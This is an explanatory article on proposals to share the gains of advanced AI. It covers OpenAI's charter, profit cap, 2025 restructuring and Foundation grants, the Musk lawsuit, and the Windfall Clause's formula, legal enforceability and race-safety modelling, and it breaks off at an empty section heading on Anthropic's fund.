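# Proposals for sharing the benefits of advanced AI across humanity

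## Why AI's gains may concentrate, and OpenAI's promise to spread them

Benefit sharing is the deliberate effort to bring the economic and social gains of artificial intelligence (AI) to people who would not otherwise receive them. Proposals include charitable pledges by single companies, funds that would hold shares in AI companies for a whole country, and schemes for sharing computing power between states. They all respond to a worry that advanced AI could make the world much richer while most of the new wealth stays with a few companies, their shareholders and the countries that host them.

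*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a binding pledge by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits, and explained why AI's gains may concentrate. A company that replaces workers with software pays less in wages and keeps more for its owners. Because a small part of the population owns most capital, this raises inequality. AI may also favour very large firms, because serving one more customer costs little and because a system that can apply what it learned in one field to another gives an advantage to companies that work in many fields at once. Governments can tax the winners, but taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. Poorer countries could miss out on that revenue, while automation also undercuts the cheap factory labour that many of them have relied on to grow.

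Economists do not agree on how concentrated AI's gains will become. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that AI systems might work best inside a single industry, which would produce many separate monopolies rather than a global giant. Systems that learn from less data would weaken the advantage of companies that hold a lot of it. The case for acting early therefore rests more on how bad extreme concentration would be than on any confident prediction that it will happen.

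A company or government that wants to spread the gains can give people money, shares in AI companies, access to AI systems, or the means to build such systems (computing power, models, data and training). Money is useful to anyone, but the giver can stop providing it. Shares carry a lasting claim on profits, though their value can fall. Access helps only people who have an internet connection and a use for the product. The means to build AI systems let people, including malicious ones, make systems that suit their own needs.

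Sharing AI's benefits is different from sharing control over it, meaning a say in how companies develop and use it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which a malicious user could use to find poisons. The benefits could be shared without sharing control if only a few approved researchers ran the tool but the medicines reached everyone who needed them. Sharing control might not widen access either, since the public could vote to restrict it.

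### The charter and the profit cap

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". By AGI it means AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. In its 2018 charter, under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use whatever say it has in how AGI is deployed for "the benefit of all", and not to enable uses that "unduly concentrate power". The charter also states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest.

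The charter doesn't specify how much OpenAI must share, with whom, or by when. OpenAI could claim to have kept the promise by giving away half its profits, selling a cheap subscription in every country, or helping to cure a disease, and the text provides no way to determine which of these it owed. It also doesn't specify who decides when AGI has arrived.

A year later, OpenAI (2019) said that it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure let it raise that much while keeping the mission first. So it created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company because investors could earn no more than a fixed multiple of what they put in. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which could return up to $1 billion. If that stake eventually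 earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap in advance and expected multiples after the first round to be lower than 100, though people often quote that figure as if it covered everyone. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. At a multiple of nine, a $10 million investment could return no more than $90 million, so the nonprofit's claim on further returns would begin far sooner than at a multiple of 100.

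The promise specified who would give, who would receive and what would trigger the payments, but it was incomplete. The money would go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI set no rule for how the nonprofit should pass it on to the rest of humanity. The arrangement included some protections, as the nonprofit's board controlled the company and only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees. But OpenAI also reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes", and it did so six years later.

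### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge after "engagement and prompting" from both attorneys general.

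The deal closed on October 28, 2025. The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the ownership at closing as 26% for the Foundation (worth about $130 billion), roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for other investors and current and former employees. The deal removed the profit cap, and all of these owners now hold ordinary stock that rises in proportion to the company's value.

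The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. If OpenAI Group's share price has grown more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation receives additional shares, and the higher the price, the more it receives.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake, which is slightly smaller than Microsoft's. Class N stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells the company or creates other stock that can vote on directors. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N stock. At closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who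 chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year there would be a second Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board.

The memorandum is the arrangement's most concrete means of enforcement. Disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end it alone. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a weakening of its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI Group must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission. It must also share benefits through access rather than cash, by supplying the Foundation, free of charge, with the AI models, research and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree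 about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

Yet the attorneys general obtained almost no commitments on distribution. The memorandum sets no minimum or deadline for the Foundation's yearly giving and does not require any of it to go outside the United States. It comes closest with a general duty to carry out the charitable purpose, and it also states that the Foundation's Californian assets benefit the people of California. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies them in this case as "all of humanity", most of whom cannot vote for the attorney general.

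The 2018 charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. The California Attorney General had required in the memorandum that it be published as the principles OpenAI Group will use to carry out the mission. Altman published five new principles in April 2026. According to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), they leave out the charter's pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first. In another statement that year, OpenAI spoke of distributing AI's benefits "as widely as possible", which is no more definite than the 2018 wording.

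### What the nonprofit gained and what it gave up

Whether the nonprofit gained from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Under the cap, it would be paid only after the capped investors and employees. If *V* is everything the company ever pays out or is worth, and *K* is the most that all the capped investors and employees together could receive, the nonprofit's claim was *V* − *K*, or nothing if *V* was smaller than *K*. Under the new terms its claim is 0.26 × *V*, which is more than its old claim if *V* is less than about 1.35 times *K*.

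OpenAI has not published a figure for *K*. Suppose, only to make the comparison concrete, that it was $1 trillion:

| Company's total value | Nonprofit's claim under the cap | A fixed 26% shareholding |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

A different *K* would move the crossing point without changing the pattern. Under the old structure, every further dollar would have gone to the nonprofit once investors had reached their caps. Now the nonprofit gets 26 cents of each of those dollars, and the other shareholders get 74 cents, without limit. The nonprofit's share will shrink if OpenAI Group issues new stock that the Foundation does not buy.

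The warrant could give the Foundation more stock, but it would have to be very large to restore the Foundation's old claim. In the bottom row of the table, the Foundation would need to end up with 90% of the company. OpenAI calls the extra stock "significant" but doesn't give a number of shares.

The restructuring therefore gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but less if it captures a large part of the world's income. That second possibility was the reason for the cap, and it is also the case in which benefit sharing matters most.

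OpenAI's defence is partly about timing. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the company's announcement, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) argued that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit's old claim paid nothing until investors had received their full multiple, which might have taken decades or never happened. The company also argues that it needs ordinary stock to raise capital and to attract and keep staff, and that a Foundation with shares grows richer as the business does. This argument has some merit, because a claim on a company's profits is worth very little if the company cannot pay for its computers. But the cap had not deterred every large investor, since Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, according to the Daily Journal's account of the later trial.

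Critics care at least as much about control. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, argues that OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit so that it would have a legally enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors. The campaign later compared the old and new terms and concluded that the charter had survived as a safeguard but the nonprofit's governance of AGI itself had not. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

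While OpenAI was still negotiating, critics writing in Tech Policy Press had asked it to write the absolute priority of the mission over profit into the new company's founding documents. They got this for safety and security, where the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. But directors may weigh shareholders' returns against the public purpose when they set prices, choose which countries to serve or decide what to do with profits, and these decisions determine how widely the benefits spread. The critics seem to be right on this point, since the attorneys general secured a lot on safety but left distribution to the judgement of the two boards.

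### What the Foundation has given

At the closing, Taylor announced that the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to two areas. One is health, including open datasets and funding for scientists. The other is "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI's risks, modeled on the cybersecurity industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that he gave no timeline for spending the money.

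The Foundation's wealth has grown much faster than its giving. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in stock and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, or roughly 0.025% of its year-end holdings.

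Giving picked up in 2026. Over eight months the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing. At that pace it would need nearly 17 years to commit $25 billion. American foundations must distribute at least 5% of their endowment each year, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. Neither attorney general's published terms require the OpenAI Foundation to meet any such minimum.

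The Foundation has been slow to give partly because its wealth is almost entirely stock in OpenAI, which is not yet publicly traded, and partly because an organisation that gave away $41 million one year cannot sensibly give away billions the next. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, which should make the shares easier to sell and slow giving harder to excuse.

It is also worth asking who receives the money. In October 2026 the Foundation announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits through its People-First AI Fund, and as the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) explains, all of them are in 35 American states and Washington, D.C. The health grants could reach much further, because a new treatment or an open dataset can help people anywhere. Still, they help the rest of the world only through research that someone must first complete, and then turn into medicine that people can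 afford. (OpenAI's separate proposal for a public wealth fund, which would pay returns directly to people, is not a commitment of the Foundation's own money.)

### Who can enforce the original purpose

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a competing AI company, gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose of those gifts.

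Musk tried several legal routes. He sought relator status from California's attorney general, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf as a private person. The attorney general refused in April 2025, as OpenAI told the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk also sued on behalf of the nonprofit itself, but the court dismissed those claims in May 2025, ruling that he had no standing (no legal right to bring them). OpenAI (2026) relied on that ruling in an April 2026 filing and argued that supervising the nonprofit was the job of the two attorneys general.

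In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the third route open by letting Musk go to trial as a donor, over conditions he said he had attached to his gifts. OpenAI had objected that the money reached it through an intermediary. The judge answered that accepting this argument "would significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

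On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued after a three-year limit expired, and the judge dismissed the claims on that ground, as Fortune (2026) reported. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Musk said the next day that he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

A donor who attached specific conditions to a gift and sues promptly may therefore still get a hearing. No one else among the intended beneficiaries has won one. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, concludes that private individuals are unreliable enforcers of a nonprofit's duties. Musk is a fair example, since he is a direct competitor and for months sought more than $100 billion for himself before asking that the money go to the nonprofit. That leaves the attorneys general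 of two American states, who can hold OpenAI to the terms they negotiated, but those terms don't set an amount that it must share.

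## The Windfall Clause: a pledge to give away extreme profits

OpenAI's charter does not specify how much the company must share. The Windfall Clause, a pledge for companies to sign, would set the amount before anyone knows which company, if any, will have to pay it.

The forum entry *Windfall clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagined a very high profit threshold, say a trillion dollars a year. Shareholders would receive the profits below it, and everything above it would be divided equally among all of humanity. He thought signing would cost a company almost nothing, because any one company was so unlikely to reach the threshold. He also suggested that if one state's economy ever exceeded 90% of world output, it would share the excess with everyone.

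The 2020 report by O'Keefe and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, added a formula, a legal argument and sketches of how to spend the money. They offered these as a starting point and wrote that they were "not very confident" that companies should adopt the clause.

### The windfall function

The formula, called the windfall function, measures a company's yearly pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Windfall profits begin at about 1% of GWP. The function has brackets like those of an income tax, each with a marginal rate, which is the percentage owed only on profits within that bracket.

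The report's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). O'Keefe and colleagues chose the profit figure for convenience, not as a prediction.

| Profits as a share of GWP | Marginal rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
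| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | nothing |

The company owes $488.12 billion, slightly less than 10% of its profits. Under Bostrom's version, taken literally, it would have owed $4 trillion. The later function takes less so that signatories have a reason to keep growing. A company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, before tax, and the total it owes never jumps when its profits enter a new bracket.

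The brackets depend on GWP because a fixed sum can become a much smaller share of the world economy over a few decades. A trillion dollars is about 1% of a $100 trillion world economy but less than 0.4% of a $268 trillion one. If AI makes the whole world much richer, a profit that looks enormous today may be fairly ordinary, and the clause should apply only to a company that earns far more than others.

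The 1% bracket would raise little money, but it has other purposes. It lets the distributor, the body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on, practice with small sums. People can also debate spending proposals on their merits before anyone has trillions at stake. And a company that has paid for several years will find it hard to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

### What today's companies would owe

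Apple, the world's most profitable technology company in 2018, would have owed nothing that year because its profits were about 0.06% of gross world product. Only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had profits above 0.1%.

In a world economy of $100 trillion, somewhat smaller than the present one, payments would begin at a profit of $100 billion. A company that earned $150 billion before tax would owe 1% of the last $50 billion, which is $500 million, or a third of 1% of its profit. The 20% rate would begin at $1 trillion. The most profitable company in the world earns several hundred billion dollars less than that, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

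A fast-growing AI company can be worth a great deal and owe nothing under the Windfall Clause. Investors valued Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, at close to $1 trillion in 2026, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported. Its revenue for the first nine months of that year was $33.2 billion, 13 times what it had been a year earlier, but it made a net loss of $104 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Most of that loss was a $94 billion accounting charge. Even without the charge, the company would have owed nothing, because it also lost money on its operations in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If all $17 billion of that quarter's revenue had been profit, and the company had kept this up for a year, its $68 billion in profit would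 still have been too little to trigger a payment.

Anthropic's shareholders have therefore already gained a fortune that the function does not count. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and listed some variants. One would base payments on a company's market value, which managers can't easily push down without angering shareholders. But a company might then owe cash in a year when it made no profit.

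Another variant avoids that problem by using shares. When profits or market value passed a set level, the company would issue new shares to a nonprofit, diluting everyone else's stake. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant works similarly, though it depends on OpenAI's share price and isn't tied to the world economy. A third option is to cap what each share can pay out, as OpenAI once did for its investors.

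### Why a company might sign

A company that signs the pledge starts to benefit early. O'Keefe and colleagues expect goodwill from customers and an advantage in hiring, since some AI researchers care about what their employer does with its power. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. But that study measured companies' overall reputations, and a single promise that may never cost anything would presumably have a much smaller effect.

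The political argument is more convincing. If one company captured a noticeable share of the world's income while many people lost their jobs, governments would be under great pressure to tax it heavily or seize it. The realistic alternative to the clause may therefore be worse for the company. A promise to share profits worldwide also gives foreign governments a reason to leave the company alone.

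Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made a similar calculation in 1946. It had earned huge profits during the development of the atomic bomb and feared criticism and nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had profited.

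### The expected cost, and why timing matters

Directors of an American company must act in its interest, so they can't simply give its money away. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts generally defer to directors' business decisions, including gifts whose benefits are uncertain, but they require gifts to be reasonable. To judge what is reasonable, the courts look to the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income.

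Under the illustrative function, payments would exceed 10% of profits once profits passed about 1.9% of GWP. A judge who looked only at the final bill might well call it unreasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the clause to stock options. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. The pay would have been absurd if anyone had known the outcome, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

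To estimate the clause's expected cost, the report supposes that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year, forever, from 2060. Money due later counts for less now, so the calculation takes 10% off for each year of waiting:

expected cost = 1% × $488.12 billion × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + 0.9⁴³ + …) ≈ $649 million

(Discounting at 10% usually means dividing by 1.1 for each year, which would give about $1.08 billion.) O'Keefe and colleagues note that $649 million is about 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. This comparison makes the pledge look more expensive than it is, because Gilead gave its money in a single year, while $649 million is the cost of the whole pledge.

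The result depends heavily on the 41-year wait. The same formula with other delays and probabilities gives:

| Years until windfall | Expected cost at a 1% chance | Expected cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | $0.65 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 20 | $5.9 billion | $59 billion |
| 10 | $17 billion | $170 billion |

If a windfall were only ten years away, the payments would be smaller because the world economy would be smaller. But even if GWP were only $100 trillion, the cost at a 1% chance would be over $6 billion, nearly ten times the original estimate. A company that could foresee a windfall would also be unlikely to put its chances as low as 1%.

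This weakens both the legal case and the business case. Directors can defend a promise that costs $649 million by pointing to goodwill and easier hiring, but they would struggle to justify $170 billion on those grounds. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations, so their directors probably have more legal freedom to sign than directors of an ordinary company, but the promise would cost just as much.

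O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that a company's willingness to sign should fall as its chance of a windfall rises, and wrote that "the clock is ticking". They suggested that companies with better prospects could sign up to smaller payments. This might persuade those companies to sign, but it would mean that the companies most likely to pay had pledged the least.

Investors might also object. In the discussion under *FHI Report*, the forum post that announced the proposal, one commenter described a project that returns 20% before tax. A 25% corporate tax and a 50% windfall payment would leave the investor with 5%, too little to justify the risk. The example uses the top rate, which applies only to profits above 10% of GWP. At the 20% rate the investor would keep 11%, which could still make some projects not worth doing. A respondent agreed that the clause would discourage innovation to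 some extent but argued that its benefits would probably outweigh this.

A related worry is that investors may prefer a competitor that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed letting signatories pay in shares instead of cash. A former equity analyst pointed out in the same discussion that this changes little, because a company that must issue $1 billion of stock can spend $1 billion buying stock back, leaving it in the same position as if it had paid cash.

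### Who would receive the money

The report sets four aims for distribution. The money should do as much good as possible (effectiveness), and safeguards should stop anyone from diverting it to favoured groups (accountability). People everywhere should have some say in its use (legitimacy), and the arrangement should be attractive enough for companies to sign (company buy-in). These aims sometimes conflict. For example, letting a company influence the spending might help persuade it to sign, but one purpose of the clause is to limit the power of whoever earns the windfall.

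O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether to divide the money equally among people, equally among countries, or according to need. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that the distributor has the $488 billion from their example to give away in one year:

- Equal shares for ten billion people would be about $49 each.
- Equal shares for 195 countries would be $2.5 billion each. That is $250,000 per person in a country of 10,000 people, and less than $2 per person in a country of 1.5 billion.
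- If all of it went to the poorest billion people, each would receive $488.

Equal shares per country seem hard to defend, except as a way to win governments' support. That leaves equal shares per person or distribution by need. Distribution by need is more effective because a dollar does more for someone poor, and the charity evaluator GiveWell has found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than handing out cash. But it could seem less legitimate, since people in richer countries might resent a fund that claims to serve humanity and gives them nothing. The report suggests setting aside a fixed amount for projects in every country, possibly in proportion to population.

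It also sketches three organizations that could distribute the money. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would have experts choose the most cost-effective projects, and could bar them from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country. This suits people who care most about results. A Windfall Trust, which would make every living person an equal beneficiary, suits people who care most about equal claims. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. Companies would probably like this fund because it advertises their product, but it restricts the money to problems that involve AI.

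### Why not simply tax the windfall?

A tax has advantages over a voluntary pledge. Elected governments set it, every company has to pay it, and nobody needs to persuade a board of directors. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and agree that a private contract can't prevent a state from taxing whatever it likes. A signatory might therefore pay both the tax and its pledged share of profits. The clause's 20% bracket is close to the American corporate tax rate, so it would amount to a second layer of tax.

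Supporters' strongest argument for a clause over a tax is that tax revenue mostly stays in the country that collects it, and the countries most likely to host a company with windfall profits are already rich. A government could send the revenue abroad, but governments routinely fund projects at home when the same money would do more good elsewhere. A clause could require worldwide distribution from the start. It is also easier to arrange, because supporters need to convince a handful of companies rather than a majority of voters.

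This reply works only if companies sign, and a clause could also do harm by making taxes less likely. O'Keefe and colleagues list lower political risk, including the risk of heavy taxes, as a benefit of signing. If legislators decided against a tax because a company had promised to share its profits, and the company then got out of its pledge, the public would receive neither the tax revenue nor the promised money.

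The proposal would also let some taxes replace the clause. The 2020 report recommends that an independent body decide when a tax is good enough, and suggests that a well-designed global tax should qualify but a poorly designed national one should not. The shorter conference paper by O'Keefe and colleagues mentions a simpler rule, under which a company would be excused if its tax and clause payments together exceeded some reasonable limit. That rule would undercut the best argument for the clause, since a host country could raise its own tax and keep money that would otherwise have gone abroad.

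### Whether anyone has signed

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, even though OpenAI helped to fund the 2020 report. The post announcing the report said its authors would work with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, to take the discussion further.

The closest recent commitment is Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, announced in October 2026, which would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund would thus receive shares long before the company made a profit, let alone a windfall.

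But the additional shares are at the board's discretion, while a signatory to a Windfall Clause would owe whatever the formula produced. Anthropic has also not settled who will benefit, but says it might explore large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations". The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, whereas a Windfall Clause would be a contract with an outside distributor, which could sue the signatory.

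## How a promise to share could be made binding

A company can promise by contract to share its profits, or it can hand over stock before the profits arrive. A legislature can also force it to share. The most important difference is who holds the money if someone later wants to back out. Under a contract such as a Windfall Clause, the company holds it, so a company can easily sign one and later be tempted to get out of it.

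In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a company that made $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to get out of the clause for that year alone. Those figures fit Bostrom's original version, which took nearly everything above a trillion dollars. Under the 2020 report's brackets, the same company in a $268 trillion world economy would owe about $1.7 trillion, which is still enough to justify heavy legal spending. Leike compared the problem to the way large internet companies already avoid tax.

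### Ways out of the contract

A company might try to avoid sharing its profits by moving them to an affiliate. O'Keefe and colleagues define a signatory as a firm that has agreed to the windfall clause, so a sister company that never signed could earn the windfall and owe nothing. The contract would need to count the profits of the whole corporate group, and the parent company would have to sign too, since a subsidiary can't make promises for its owner.

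Paying profits to shareholders first wouldn't reduce what the company owes. The 2020 report counts income before tax, and dividends come out of income already counted. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a forum post on how the clause would fare in English law, also holds that dividends wouldn't avoid the obligation. But dividends could leave the company without the cash to pay, so the contract should require it to pay the distributor before the shareholders.

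Stopping a company from selling the AI itself is harder. Just before a windfall, the company could sell or license its technology for a lump sum to a buyer who hasn't made the same pledge. A contract can forbid this, or require any buyer to take on the pledge. Whether the ban is effective depends on what a court would do after the sale.

### What a court could order

In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, John Bridge, then a law student, examined how a promise to share could be made binding under English law. When a contract is broken, courts usually award damages, which aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. Damages cover only losses that were "not unlikely" when the parties signed. If a loss depends on a future event, the court multiplies it by the chance of that event, but awards nothing for it if the chance is "remote speculation".

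A windfall could look like speculation until shortly before it happened. If a company sold its most promising system a year before the windfall, the distributor would have to persuade a judge that the system was probably going to capture 1% of the world economy. To do so, it would need technical records that the company holds and may have hidden.

The other remedy is specific performance, an order to do what the contract says. Bridge found three obstacles to it:

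- Courts won't order it if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise.
- They may refuse because the promise is to pay money, which damages can normally replace.
- They won't force a company to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so the sale that breaches the clause also blocks the remedy.

Lawyers call it efficient breach when breaking a contract costs less than keeping it. The company in the 2020 report's example owes $488 billion. If it thinks a court is only 50% likely to make it pay in full, refusing costs it $244 billion on average, and it could spend nearly that much again on lawyers and still expect to save money. This leaves out the damage to its reputation, which could be large, but a company whose yearly profits equal about 2% of the world economy may not worry much about that.

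A contract could make breach more expensive than payment, but English courts strike out penalties that are out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest. Bridge thinks this rule would probably defeat one of his proposed fixes, a clause in which both sides agree in advance that a windfall is not remote speculation. He also suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, but the company would push for experts who doubt that AI will advance very far. His more promising idea is for the company to promise shares instead of cash. English courts treat some shares as unique and are therefore more likely to order the company to hand them over.

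Bridge's worries seem most serious if the company breaches before the windfall. If the company has already reported the profits and refuses to pay, the distributor can sue for a fixed debt and doesn't need to prove any probabilities. Bridge expects other common-law countries to have similar problems, but he studied only England and recommended asking an experienced barrister.

Someone also has to enforce the promise in court. The distributor could sue because it is a party to the contract, but the billions of people it is supposed to serve probably couldn't unless the contract gave them that right. A distributor that depended on the company's goodwill might settle for too little, and before the first windfall it would have almost no money to sue the richest company in the world. Naming several distributors in different countries and paying for their lawyers from the start would help.

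Worse, a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings themselves, a possibility that O'Keefe and colleagues raised and that Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) repeat in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Better drafting can't do much about this, because court orders depend on banks, officials and other companies obeying them, and a government that relied on the company for its tax revenue or its defence might not insist that they do.

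### Whether companies would want to keep the pledge

Enforcement would matter less if signing were in the companies' own interests. Bova and colleagues argue that it often would be, because a pledge to share the winner's gains makes a race to build advanced AI less dangerous for everyone in it.

The analysis builds on an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which companies race to develop AI. Each company has some level of capability and chooses how much to invest in safety. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the whole prize. Each company therefore has a reason to cut safety a little to get ahead.

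How far companies cut safety depends on enmity, *e*, which measures how bad a rival's victory would be for a company on a scale from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). When every company knows the others' capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second company divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so the winner is reckless when its lead is narrow and enmity is high.

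Now suppose that every company pledges a share *τ* of the prize to good causes. Let *d* measure how bad a company finds those donations on the same scale, so that 0 is as good as keeping the money. The pledge changes the race as if enmity had fallen to:

*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

Sharing part of the prize with causes that the losing companies also value makes winning less valuable and losing less painful. Companies therefore give up less safety to get ahead.

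For example, the lead might be 0.2, enmity 0.8 and *d* 0.2. A payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping everything.

| Share of prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 27% | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Even the winner does better by pledging 80%, because it still receives most of the prize, which would probably be lost without the pledge. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. If companies sign before a leader emerges, a suitable pledge can in theory guarantee full safety and still raise every company's expected payoff.

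They also found that companies that learn each other's capabilities after signing rarely want to withdraw. In their version, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor has joined, so a company that pulls out also frees the others and brings back the original race, with its risk of disaster. The exception is a company so far ahead that it would have been safe anyway. For that company, the pledge would only lower its payoff. With a lead of 0.8 in the example above, an 80% pledge would cut it from 1 to 0.84.

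The result depends on some demanding assumptions. Every competitor has to sign, including any in countries with no interest in the scheme. A disaster has to hurt all the companies equally, and it must be impossible to reach a windfall without risking a disaster. The companies must also care about the donations. If they regard money given away as no better than a disaster (*d* = 1), enmity in the formula does not change, and the pledge costs the winner money without making anyone safer. The size of the pledge also matters. A 10% pledge hardly changes the risk in the table, and the company in the 2020 report's example gives up slightly less than 10% of its profits.

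The model also doesn't settle the problem that troubled Leike and Bridge, because a competitor that doesn't want to withdraw during the race may still not want to pay after winning it. In the bottom row, a competitor that has won safely gets 0.84 if it pays and 1 if it refuses. Rivals who expect it to refuse will race as if nobody had pledged anything, so the safety benefit needs enforcement as much as the money does.

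A clause might make racing worse in practice, although it can't in the model, where the pledge never raises enmity. First, it might bind only some companies. If the more careful companies signed and investors moved their money to the rest, the careless ones would be more likely to win. The rule that nobody is bound until everyone has joined prevents this, but it lets a single holdout stop the scheme. Second, a pledge might encourage a company to hurry, by letting it tell its staff and the public that its victory would be everyone's. Neither argument shows that a clause would do harm on balance, but the first is a good reason not to settle for a few signatures.

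### Shares: Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

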